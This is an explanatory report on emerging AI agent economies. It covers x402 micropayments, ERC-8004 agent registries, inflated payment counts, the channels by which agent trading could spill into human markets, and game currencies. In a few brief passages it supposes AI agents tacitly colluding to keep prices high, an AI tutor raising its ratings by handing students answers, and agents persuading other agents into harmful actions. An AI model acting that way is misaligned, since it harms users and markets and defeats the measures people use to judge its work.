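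The shifts were mostly modest. When each token was described as worth $10, Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing for a person, would accept a guaranteed payout 0.67 tokens smaller in place of a gamble that averaged 10 tokens. GPT-5.6's choices did not change. No one was paid, so the results show only how models respond to a description of value. Still, a trial with worthless credits could make some agents seem more willing to take risks than they would be with a user's savings.

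Small real payments might not solve this. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure sum about 10% below a gamble's average value when that value was $10, and about 24% below when it was $10 million. The direction of such changes is also not always predictable. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the units of a game's payoffs, with no consequence for anyone, moved Grok's cooperation rate by up to 0.636. The five models tested often moved in opposite directions.

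A closed currency can still create incentives if it buys something scarce inside the sandbox. Energy had no dollar price in any of Zhang and Shang's worlds, but agents gave it away and lent it when it kept them running. Convertibility also gives the agents' owners an incentive. Nobody outside these experiments could exchange an agent's winnings for money, so nobody had a reason to buy it a better model or tell it to cheat.

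## How separate is today's agent economy from the human one?

Agents already working on the internet use real money, unlike those in the experiments above. Most publicly observable payments between programs are in digital dollars, which the recipient can exchange for ordinary ones.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research the card company commissioned, describes two kinds of agent spending. In the first, an agent buys something for a person, such as a flight, and the payment looks like any other online purchase and suits a card. This spending is part of the human economy. In the second, one program pays another a small sum, often well under a dollar, for data or computing time. A fixed card fee would exceed the price of many of these purchases, so developers have turned to blockchains, which are public records of transactions shared among many computers. This second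 kind of spending is closer to a sandbox economy, and anyone can count the payments because the records are public.

### How an agent pays with x402

The most widely used system for these small payments is x402, an open standard that makes payment part of a web request. Coinbase, an American crypto company, introduced it in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's engineers reserved for payments in the 1990s but that was never widely used.

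Suppose the hotel assistant wants tonight's room rates from a data service that charges one cent. Coinbase's *How x402 works* sets out the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant asks the service's server for the rates.
2. The server replies that payment is required and gives the price, the address to pay and the currencies it accepts.
3. The assistant signs a message authorising a transfer of one cent in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. It repeats its request with the signed message attached.
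4. The server passes the message to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain side. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid, and the server looks up the rates.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, usually paying the network fee itself.
6. The server sends the assistant the rates and confirms the payment.

The x402 facilitator never holds the money, according to the documentation of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports the standard. It also doesn't check that the service did the work. If an agent pays a cent for current rates and receives last week's, the payment has already gone through. *A402* (2026) proposes a payment system that would tie payment to completion of the work.

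Nobody approves the purchase while it happens. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, notes that this leaves nowhere to put a confirmation step or a hold. The payments are also too small to trigger most value limits and too numerous for most count limits. This process includes almost none of the gates that Tomašev and colleagues propose. The main limit is the balance of the assistant's wallet, because an assistant with $10 can't lose more than $10 until somebody adds money.

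### Dollar coins and network tokens

Sellers on x402 can accept any standard token on the blockchains they use, but Hodge found that 99.6% of the value moved in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that is convertible from the start. A developer can buy $10 of USDC for an agent to spend, and the data service that receives it can sell it for ordinary dollars. This also means that agents and people share the risk of a run on the coin.

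The other design is a network with its own token. A token that anyone can trade provides little of the insulation of the agent-only currency in the DeepMind proposals, even though this design sounds closer to it. Suppose a service costs 5 tokens at $2 each, or $10. If speculators who have never used the network push the token up to $4, the service costs $20 until the seller lowers its price in tokens, and a user who puts in $100 gets 25 tokens instead of 50. Problems inside the network can also affect people outside it. If a bidding fault makes thousands of agents sell their tokens, the price falls for everyone who holds them, including people with no agent.

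A tradeable token is as convertible as a dollar stablecoin, and changes in its price give the agent and human economies another way to affect each other. An open token market has no equivalent of the supervised exchange in the DeepMind design.

The two designs also mix in practice. In October 2025, the PING project let buyers create its meme coin, a token people buy mainly to speculate, by sending small USDC payments through x402. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* attributes much of the early surge in x402 payments to speculative experiments like this one. Agent platforms also use the dollar system. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists Virtuals Protocol among x402's facilitators, with nearly 2 million USDC payments worth $4.3 million.

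*AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partly separate system. Agents would hold accounts at a bank run by smart contracts and pay one another by changing the balances, without moving any assets. The bank would pool the money behind the accounts, keep part in reserve and invest the rest. In the paper's experiments, this left 52 to 77% less money idle than giving each agent its own wallet. Payments would stay inside the bank, but investment losses could come in from outside, and the bank would need larger reserves if many agents tended to withdraw money at the same time.

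### A public register of agents

x402 moves money but tells an agent nothing about whom it is paying. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard to fill this gap on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, gives its purpose as "enabling open-ended agent economies", so it is meant for agents that deal with strangers across company lines.

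The ERC-8004 standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores ratings from clients, who can attach an x402 receipt as proof of purchase. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone else redo the work. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) says that the standard's designers withdrew this registry for rework and that it is not part of the official deployment.

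This resembles the directory of agents that Tomašev and colleagues want, except that nobody verifies an agent's legal owner. Owners can also sell an agent's identity, and Singh warns that the buyer gets the agent's reputation too.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. Even these agents may not be in use, because the test only checks that a service is listed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little operation.

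Ownership is concentrated too. The top 1% of wallets hold more than half of the agents on Ethereum and on Base. Some of this has an ordinary explanation. For example, the agent platform Olas keeps 605 identities, each linked to a separate service, in one shared contract.

The ratings have worse problems. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a second wallet and rate from there. To detect this, Xiong and colleagues traced the first deposit in each reviewer's wallet to its source and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same place. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged ratings left 86.8% of rated agents on Base with none.

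Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls a group of wallets, because a company may fund wallets for many customers. But the wallets in the largest groups also rated long lists of agents with the same scores and labels. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

Faking a reputation is also cheap. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs one rating of 11 × 95 − 10 × 80 = 245 to reach 95. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent such large ratings, but the median agent would still need only one perfect score to pass 90. On Base, posting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent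 there had received 70 cents in payments.

The standard's designers warn against using unfiltered averages and expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services do not yet exist. For now, if a shop admitted only agents with an average score above 90, almost anyone could meet that threshold for less than a cent.

### How much of the traffic is real?

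In the best-known count of agent payments, Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, found more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that over 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. Chainalysis also found that new wallets now make their first payment a median of 18 minutes after their first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025, and that about 90% of qualifying active wallets receive more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón interprets the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work.

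The number of payments is a poor measure of use, because fake payments cost almost nothing. Facilitators usually pay the network fee, and the blockchain doesn't show who controls a wallet, so an operator can pay itself as many times as it likes. Some public rankings list services by number of payments, which gives operators a reason to do this.

Ling and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to separate real payments from manufactured ones. They collected all 136.7 million USDC payments that 30 known facilitators relayed on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. Their count is close to Chainalysis's, so the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the payments.

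The usual signs of fake trading are little help here. Real agents are programs too, so they pay at all hours in tiny, identical amounts, and a legitimate company may fund thousands of customers' wallets from one account. The researchers therefore checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group. They mapped the payments together with the transfers that filled the wallets beforehand and emptied them afterwards. They grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder or had improbably similar addresses. They did not count exchanges as funders, since exchanges send money to many unrelated people.

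| Class of payment | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no group linking payer and recipient | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one hub, which returned 98% of the money to the group's funder. The whole operation used up only $6,917.

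Internal payments aren't necessarily fake, since a payment company might be moving money among wallets it runs for real customers. But those payments would be the company's bookkeeping and wouldn't be evidence of millions of separate purchases.

The genuine part was worth at most $20.3 million, the total that the researchers could not prove fictitious. They could trace only $187,861 from unlinked payers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The first figure is about a hundred times the second, and blockchain data can't establish the true value between them. The smaller figure isn't a strict minimum, because the method may have missed ties between payers and sellers, but it also excludes every service outside the catalogue.

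Ling and colleagues also trained a model to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour, and it flagged 88% of them as resembling manufactured traffic. This is weaker evidence because the model was trained on people's guesses about which wallets looked organic, and a real agent may look artificial to a person.

The timing of the traffic supports the view that low cost explains much of the payment count. Network fees for all 136.7 million payments would come to about $356,000, which the facilitators covered. The largest lasting fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging, though some of the big groups were also shutting down that month. During the surge of November 2025, the number of paying wallets fell from about 175,000 to 119,000 while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 541, the opposite of what a product winning new users would normally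 show.

These results also weaken the signs of real use that Chainalysis found. An operator that funds hundreds of wallets and has them all start paying at once would shorten the typical wait before a first payment. Repeat activity is no better a test, because wallets in the fictitious and internal groups were among the longest-lived in the data.

### How much of it comes from agents?

A real payment doesn't have to come from an AI agent. Any script can use x402, and a scheduled job that buys a weather report every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decided it needed one.

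Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share. TRM Labs found $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million that might be commerce. Under a loose test, any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size counted as an agent, which put the agents' share of the $25.6 million at 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. A strict test also required the payer to keep this up for months, and either to have registered under ERC-8004 or to have paid more than one seller. That reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $154,000.

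Both tests could undercount agents, as Hodge acknowledges, because they miss an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every time. The loose test could also overcount them, since an ordinary script can make payments of different sizes. Being listed in the ERC-8004 registry is weak evidence that a payer is an agent, given the state of the registry.

Visa gives a total of $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing payments identified as fake or as tests. That is within the range Ling and colleagues found. But Visa's total covers 109.6 million payments, so its filter must have kept many that Ling and colleagues would class as internal.

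The pattern continued after their data ended. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, examined payments in the summer of 2026. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the payments it attributed to agents. In one, a single wallet on Base paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days. Excluding the loops, about 2.2 million payments a month remained, spread across thousands of buyers and sellers. Most of the $2.6 billion in the title is unrelated to agents, because Bitquery counted every transfer that used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402.

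The sources disagree about how concentrated payments are on Solana. Bitquery found that no seller received more than 5.4% of very small payments there on a sample day in August, and considers Solana the blockchain most like a real market. Ling and colleagues found that one recipient had received 64.5% of x402 payments on Solana up to June. Bitquery's sample included any very small payment whose network fee someone else had covered, so it may be a poor measure of x402 payments.

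### Trade between agents or software buying services?

If agents were trading with one another, many of them would both buy and sell. The assistant that gave up the hotel room, for example, earned credits that it could spend elsewhere. Ling and colleagues found almost nothing like this. The payments form separate clusters, each with many payers around one recipient, and the 20 largest clusters account for 93% of payments. Recipients rarely send money back to their payers. Any two of the 40 largest recipients shared, on average, only 0.4% of their combined payers.

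The star shape shows that trade between agents makes up little of the total. It doesn't show that payments are fake, since customers paying an ordinary shop would also form a star. But fictitious and internal payments dominate these figures, so a small market among agents could go unnoticed.

Customers paying for real services in the catalogue were much busier at some hours than at others, as one would expect if people were setting the tasks. On a scale where 0 means the same rate around the clock, the median for these customers was 0.79, compared with 0.12 for the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious ones.

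Grigera Naón describes developers who give an agent an allowance, which it spends on current web data, help from a more capable AI model or a security check on code. The money comes from a person or a company and goes to whoever runs the service.

Few sellers earn much. Ling and colleagues traced 25,163 listings in the catalogue to 811 recipients, of which only 249 had ever earned $10. According to Bitquery, the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026. A small core of sellers seems steady, since about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 that received ten or more payments in July were still trading a month later.

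The visible agent economy therefore consists mostly of people's software buying small services from firms and developers, alongside a much larger number of payments between accounts controlled by the same party. Some of the unattributed payments may come from agents that earn money from other agents and spend it, but nobody has shown that this happens on any scale.

The boundary between the agent economy and the human one is open to money. Dollars enter through a wallet and leave through a seller. The x402 payment standard doesn't limit movement in either direction, though the law may impose conditions on the companies that issue or exchange stablecoins. Agent payments are also becoming more closely connected to conventional ones. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched a body to run x402. The body's 40 members included Visa, Mastercard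 and American Express, and the standard now covers cards as well as stablecoins.

For now, the small sums involved limit the agent economy's effect on everyone else more than any boundary does. TRM Labs' total of $52.7 million covers about 16 months. In August 2026 alone, a single service for moving USDC between blockchains handled about $2.3 billion.

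## How could trading between agents affect human markets?

If agent payments grow well beyond today's small sums, the risk to everyone else will depend partly on the share of economic activity that passes through agent markets, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Trading between agents could affect human markets through at least seven channels, only some of which involve money crossing the boundary.

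| Channel | How the effect reaches people | Evidence so far | Possible gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Agents bid up computing power, energy or data | Conjecture | Quotas or charges on inputs |
| Currency and reserves | Redemptions force sales of government debt | Estimates for stablecoins, none for agents | Cash reserves, daily limits |
| Credit and collateral | Agent assets lose value and lenders take losses | Conjecture for agents | Limits on pledging agent assets |
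| Liability | Principals or their trading partners pay for mistakes | Small observed cases | Spending ceilings, insurance |
| Work | Firms buy from agents what they used to pay people to do | Models and conjecture | Limits on what agents may sell |
| Information | Outsiders copy prices from the sandbox | Conjecture for sandboxes | Delayed or private prices |
| Shared models | One fault affects agents on both sides | Models | None at the boundary |

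### Computing power, energy and data

Agents need the same chips and electricity as other software. If they trade more and supply doesn't keep up, prices rise for hospitals, shops and other users. Agents could also outbid people for data, such as an exclusive feed of hotel prices.

Bargaining could add a lot to this demand for computing. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", where assistants bargain at increasing speed to get their users the best deal. Suppose two assistants make 10 offers each over a hotel room, and each offer uses a tenth of a cent of computing. A million such bookings a day cost $20,000. If every assistant makes 1,000 offers because its rival does, the cost rises to $2 million, with no more rooms than before. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that the extra computing goes into working out what people want and reaching agreement. That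 depends on whether the extra offers put guests in rooms that suit them better or only shift a few dollars between the two parties.

A closed currency would not stop this, because the chips and power stations are outside the sandbox. The gate would have to control inputs, for example by charging a cent per offer. A thousand offers would then cost an assistant's owner $10, which few people would pay to save $5 on a room.

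Agents might also trade the input itself. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios in which agents buy and sell electricity on a smart grid. The agents might all follow one another and make prices swing, or they might tacitly collude, keeping prices high without ever agreeing to.

### The hollow economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents could also use up real resources without serving people, by producing output that does well on every measure but fails its purpose. One of their examples is an AI tutor that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. Its ratings go up and it uses chips and electricity, but the students learn less.

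In their model, the amount of such wasted output is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can check, and *τ* is how closely the agents' work matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, people can check 600 of them, and *τ* is 0.9. The waste is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 hours. If agents do 10,000 hours and people can still check only 600, the waste is 0.1 × 0.94 × 10,000 = 940 hours. Ten times as much work produces over 23 times as much waste, even though *τ* hasn't changed.

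The model subtracts this waste from what people can consume or invest. If the waste grows faster than productivity, the result is a "hollow economy", in which official output booms as agents write code, trade and file lawsuits, but less and less of it is useful to anyone. Firms continue to automate because they keep the savings and bear only part of the loss when unchecked work fails.

Catalini and colleagues model these quantities but do not estimate them from data. Their argument also relies on people discovering the waste slowly. An owner who sees an agent waste $50 every week will probably switch it off, but a hidden flaw in software can go unnoticed for years.

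The manufactured x402 payments show that heavy activity can be useless, but also that useless activity can be cheap. One group's 31.6 million payments used up only $6,917. To use up much of an economy's resources, agents would have to do expensive work that nobody needs.

Whether all of this counts as waste is partly a moral question. The model can treat the agents' consumption as a benefit, as people might if they saw AI systems as successors rather than tools. A transfer of resources from people to agents could then increase total welfare.

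### The currency and its reserves

A run on an agent currency could affect people who have never used it. If holders lose confidence and redeem their currency, the issuer has to sell reserves to pay them, which can lower the price of similar assets everywhere. A currency without reserves would fall in value instead, and its holders would bear the losses.

Researchers have measured this channel better than the others, though only for stablecoins in general. *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) study, looks at US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government. Stablecoin issuers held about $153 billion of them at the end of 2025. When issuers buy more bills, the price tends to rise and the yield, the annual return to a buyer, tends to fall.

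The same news can affect both stablecoins and government debt, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Ahmed and Aldasoro therefore used swings in crypto prices that shares, interest rates and other financial indicators could not explain. These swings change the demand for stablecoins but should have little other effect on Treasury bills. In daily data from January 2021 to March 2025, an inflow into stablecoins of $3.5 billion over five trading days lowered the yield on three-month bills by 2.5 to 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The effect was 5 to 8 basis points when bills were scarce and not statistically significant when they were plentiful.

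If holders of a hypothetical $17.5 billion agent currency with reserves in Treasury bills redeemed a fifth of it within a week, the issuer would have to pay out $3.5 billion, the same amount as the inflow in the study. If outflows have the opposite effect to inflows, the three-month yield would rise by 2.5 to 3.5 basis points, or by 5 to 8 if bills were scarce. Even a rise of 8 basis points would lower the price of a $1 million three-month bill by only about $200. If the government issued $100 billion of new three-month bills at that higher yield, it would pay about $20 million more in interest.

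An orderly redemption of this size would therefore do little harm, but a panic could be worse. Most of the study's data come from a growing market, where issuers could choose when to buy, but an issuer facing a run must sell at once. Ahmed and Aldasoro think their estimates may understate the effect of such forced sales. The original summary of *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (2025) reported that outflows raised yields by 6 to 8 basis points, but the February 2026 revision no longer presents this as a finding.

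The hypothetical currency also differs from the stablecoins in the study. Tether, the largest issuer, kept about 63% of its reserves in Treasury bills, and Circle kept about 32%. An issuer with all its reserves in bills would have to sell more of them for each dollar it paid out. But if the holders put their dollars into a fund that buys Treasury bills, much of the effect would cancel out.

The issuer could keep part of its reserves in cash, or cap daily redemptions as a supervised exchange might. A cap of $100 million a day would spread these sales over 35 days.

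Problems in human markets can also spread to agent economies. USDC, the stablecoin that most agents now use on x402, briefly lost its fixed value around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. That was two years before x402 existed, but a similar bank failure today would affect the agents' money too.

### Credit and collateral

Loans can connect the two economies even if few people exchange one currency for the other. Suppose a company borrows $100 from a bank and pledges $150 of agent currency as collateral. If a fault in the agents' bidding then cuts the currency's value by 40%, the collateral is worth only $90, and the bank loses $10 if the company can't repay. If the bank sells the collateral early to protect itself, it pushes the price down further and reduces the value of the collateral behind other loans.

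This kind of borrowing already exists in crypto. Ahmed and Aldasoro describe platforms where people borrow stablecoins by pledging more volatile cryptocurrencies worth more than the loan. The failures of 2022 severely strained these arrangements.

A financial link between agents' trading and human markets is still conjecture. The agents in Zhang and Shang's closed worlds lent one another energy, but nobody outside those worlds had a claim on it. The AgentBank design would create such a link by investing part of the money behind agents' accounts.

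Regulators could forbid banks from accepting agent assets as collateral, or require borrowers to pledge more of them. If a borrower pledged $250 of agent currency for a $100 loan, the currency would have to fall by more than 60% before the bank lost anything. But a simple rule about agent currency might miss a loan backed by shares in a company that owns little besides that currency.

### Losses that fall on principals

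When an agent makes a bad deal, a person or company bears the loss. In Anthropic's office market, an employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned. If a travel company's agent booked 1,000 rooms when it needed 10, the bill might leave the company unable to pay its staff.

The law does not always make clear who should pay. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find that British and EU regulation assumes the people using a technology can foresee and control its risks. With an AI agent, this knowledge is often divided between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the user, who knows the purpose but may not know the weaknesses.

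One solution is to treat the agent like a human agent or a machine, but Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for either usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. A stricter model law from the United Nations' trade law body makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its deals, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. Under that rule, the travel company would probably owe the hotel for 1,000 rooms unless the order was obviously a mistake. Under a more lenient rule, the hotel would be left with the empty rooms, so the loss reaches the human economy either way.

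The choice of rule also affects how carefully firms check their agents. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, firms spend less on checking when they pay for less of the harm. Suppose checking costs a firm $30,000 a year and prevents $80,000 of harm. The firm will check if it has to pay for all the harm, but not if it pays for only a quarter, because checking would then save it only $20,000.

Requiring insurance or a deposit would make the firm bear more of the cost. A spending ceiling could limit the loss from a single mistake, but only if it covers what the agent has promised to pay as well as what it has paid.

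### Displaced work

If agents sell translations for less than human translators charge, firms may stop hiring the translators. The translators would then spend less in shops that have never dealt with an agent.

Catalini and colleagues expect that pay for any task with easily measured results will fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the task once required. They also describe a "missing junior loop". People often learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts first, so if agents take over the entry-level jobs, fewer people become experts. A gated sandbox could then eventually run short of people qualified to review what the agents do.

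AI can displace workers without any trade between agents, since a company can replace staff with its own AI. Trade could displace more if specialised agents could hire one another for jobs that none could do alone. Limiting currency exchange between the sandbox and the human economy would not prevent that. The limit would have to apply to which services agents may sell outside the sandbox, and it would also keep cheaper services, such as translation, from people who want them.

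### Copied prices and information

In the earlier example of bets on hotel occupancy, a faulty 30% rise in the betting price cost guests $60,000, though no tokens left the sandbox. That was the cost if the hotels reacted only once, raising their rates by half as much, or 15%. But the agents also watch hotel rates, and they raise the betting price by 0.8% for every 1% rise. The 15% rise in hotel rates adds 12% to the betting price, which adds another 6% to hotel rates, and so on. Each round is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the size of the one before. The rises in hotel rates add up to 15% ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 25%, and the guests' extra bill is $100,000. If the product of the two responses were 1 or more, the prices would not settle.

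The boundary only has to block information in one direction to break this loop. If the agents could not see hotel rates, the guests would still pay the first $60,000 but not the other $40,000. If the hotels could not see the betting price, the guests would pay nothing extra. Publishing the betting price a day late would also give people time to notice a fault. They need that time because automated trading can move prices faster than people can respond, as in the American stock market's flash crash of 2010, when prices collapsed within minutes. But secrecy or delay would also deprive hotels of a forecast that is usually good.

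### When both sides run on the same model

Agents inside and outside a sealed sandbox can fail at the same time if they run on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers adapt for many products. For example, a bad update to the model could affect a hotel assistant inside the sandbox and a bank's loan agent outside it on the same day, even if the two never deal with each other.

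*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this risk. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper gives their personal views. Suppose each agent loses an average of $1 a day through its own mistakes, and on 1% of days a fault in the shared model costs every agent another $100. Among many agents, the individual mistakes average out, so the loss per agent is almost always close to $1 on days without the fault. On days with the fault, it adds $100 to the loss per agent, however many agents there are.

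Their measure of risk is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. If the worst 5% of days count, the fault occurs on one in five of them, so the expected shortfall is $1 + $100 ÷ 5 = $21 per agent. In general, it is *μ* + *Mp*/(1 − *τ*), where *μ* is the average loss from individual mistakes, *M* is the cost of the fault, *p* is its probability and 1 − *τ* is the share of days counted as worst. (This *τ* is unrelated to the one in the hollow economy model.) The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so the risk per agent is the same for a million agents as for a hundred thousand.

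### What segmentation can and can't stop

Nagaraj and Lee also use percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through random networks, to model a fault that starts in one agent. Each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a fault passes along each link with probability *q*, so each affected agent infects an average of *β* = *cq* more. If *β* is below 1, the outbreak ends after reaching a few agents. If *β* is above 1, it may spread to a large share *S* of all agents, given by *S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*).

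For example, with 10 links per agent and a 15% chance of transmission, *β* is 1.5 and a large outbreak reaches about 58% of agents. Lowering the chance to 8%, perhaps by using models with different weaknesses, reduces *β* to 0.8 and prevents large outbreaks.

Dividing the market into isolated segments also limits how far an outbreak can spread. With ten equal segments, an outbreak that starts in one can reach about 58% of that segment, or 5.8% of all agents. But an attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment can still reach 58% of the whole market. Segments also don't protect against a fault in a model they all use, because the fault is already present in each one.

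Persuasion can also get around the walls, because one agent may talk another into a harmful action without hacking it. Suppose technical links alone give a *β* of 0.8, too low for a large outbreak, and each affected agent also persuades 0.4 others on average. In the main version of the model, the two add up to 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of agents. This assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the persuasion, neither route is strong enough by itself and the outbreak dies out. But if each affected agent persuades more than one other on average, dividing the technical links into more segments cannot prevent a large outbreak, so the walls would have to block messages too.

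Using different models would not remove all the shared risk, because agents' losses can still rise together if the agents copy one another more under stress. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which Nagaraj and Lee describe, language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did, though they followed it more when told to maximise profit. The experiment did not test whether the models copy more under stress.

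The model's numbers are illustrative, and its random links poorly match today's agent payments, where thousands of payers cluster around a few recipients. A fault in one of those recipients could reach thousands of agents in one step. Nagaraj and Lee recommend capping in advance how many agents depend on any single AI model. A sandbox's operator could impose this cap inside the sandbox but could not control which models outside firms use.

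### Has a spillover already happened?

Clear cases of trades between agents moving a human market are hard to find. Small effects could easily go unnoticed, because payment records don't show how outsiders changed their prices in response. The best-known possible case involved no trades between agents.

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an imagined account of the near future. According to Asianet Newsable, the essay described agents in 2027 looking for cheaper ways to pay than cards, with most settling on stablecoins. The next day, Visa's shares fell 4.5%, Mastercard's 5.7% and American Express's 7.2%, Parameter reports. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the essay fiction and suggested it might have helped push the market down that week.

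The note probably contributed to the falls. CNN reported that other companies named in the note fell too, including DoorDash by 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR by 8.89% (quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence*, 2026). But investors were already worried about AI, so it is hard to say how much the note contributed. It is also unclear how much of the reaction was about payments, because in the scenario American Express lost customers as AI replaced office workers.

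Others disputed the scenario almost at once. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, called the risks overstated (Jaupi, *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*). Citadel Securities, a trading firm, said the essay ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

The falls in share prices came from people's expectations about agents, and no gate on agents' payments would have prevented them. The predicted loss of business had not appeared by the summer. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026) reports another quarter of double-digit revenue growth at Mastercard in July. In September, Visa's chief executive said that people were using AI to shop but that agents were not yet making the payments (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). Investors were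 bidding up Visa's shares again that month (Thoelcke, *Why Visa's Agentic Commerce Play Isn't the Threat*, 2026).

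## Can an online game keep its currency closed?

Agent economies are too new to show whether a boundary around a currency lasts, but online games have a record of more than 25 years. Players earn and spend a currency that exists only in the game, and most game companies forbid selling it for ordinary money. These companies have more control than any central bank, because they write the rules, keep every account and can remove any player. People have bought and sold game money anyway, and the companies' responses have ranged from banning large gifts to opening an exchange.

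### Faucets and sinks

A game creates money through faucets and destroys it through sinks. When a player kills a monster and collects 10 coins from it, those coins are new, so the monster is a faucet. When the player pays 4 coins to a computer-run shop for repairs, the software deletes them, so the shop is a sink. If the player buys a sword from another player, the coins change hands and the total stays the same.

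EVE Online, a space game, publishes monthly figures on its currency, ISK. Its *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for December 2025 mentions two of the faucets that create ISK, bounties and commodities. Players earn bounties by destroying computer-controlled pirates, and they sell the commodities to computer-run buyers. Taxes and fees on the players' own market are among the sinks that remove ISK from the game.

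Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that EVE's players hold 2,400 trillion ISK. In a normal month the faucets create 100 trillion and the sinks destroy 90 trillion, so the money supply grows by 10 trillion, or 0.4%. Then the faucets rise by 17%, as EVE Online reported for March 2026, and the sinks stay the same. The supply now grows by 27 trillion, or 1.1%. This fairly small change in the faucets nearly triples the growth because the supply grows by the difference between faucets and sinks.

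EVE's price indices all fell that March, although more money usually means higher prices. The price level also depends on how often each ISK changes hands and how many goods players trade. For example, if the money supply grows by 1.1%, each ISK changes hands 5% less often and players trade 2% more goods, prices fall by about 6% (1.011 × 0.95 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.94). Something like this may have happened, since EVE Online's February report found that ISK was circulating more slowly and that, over a year, prices had fallen by about 52% for minerals, 21% for ships and 13% for ship modules.

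Goods also enter a game through faucets and leave through sinks. In April 2026, EVE's players fought two large battles and mined less, and mineral prices rose by 9% (EVE Online's April report). Destroying ships removes goods from the economy and gives players a reason to build more. EverQuest, a fantasy game launched in 1999, had almost no sink for goods because its items never wore out. *Virtual Worlds* (Castronova, 2001) tracked the prices of 29 of these items and found that they fell by 29% in less than a year. Players could afford better equipment, but the game became too easy.

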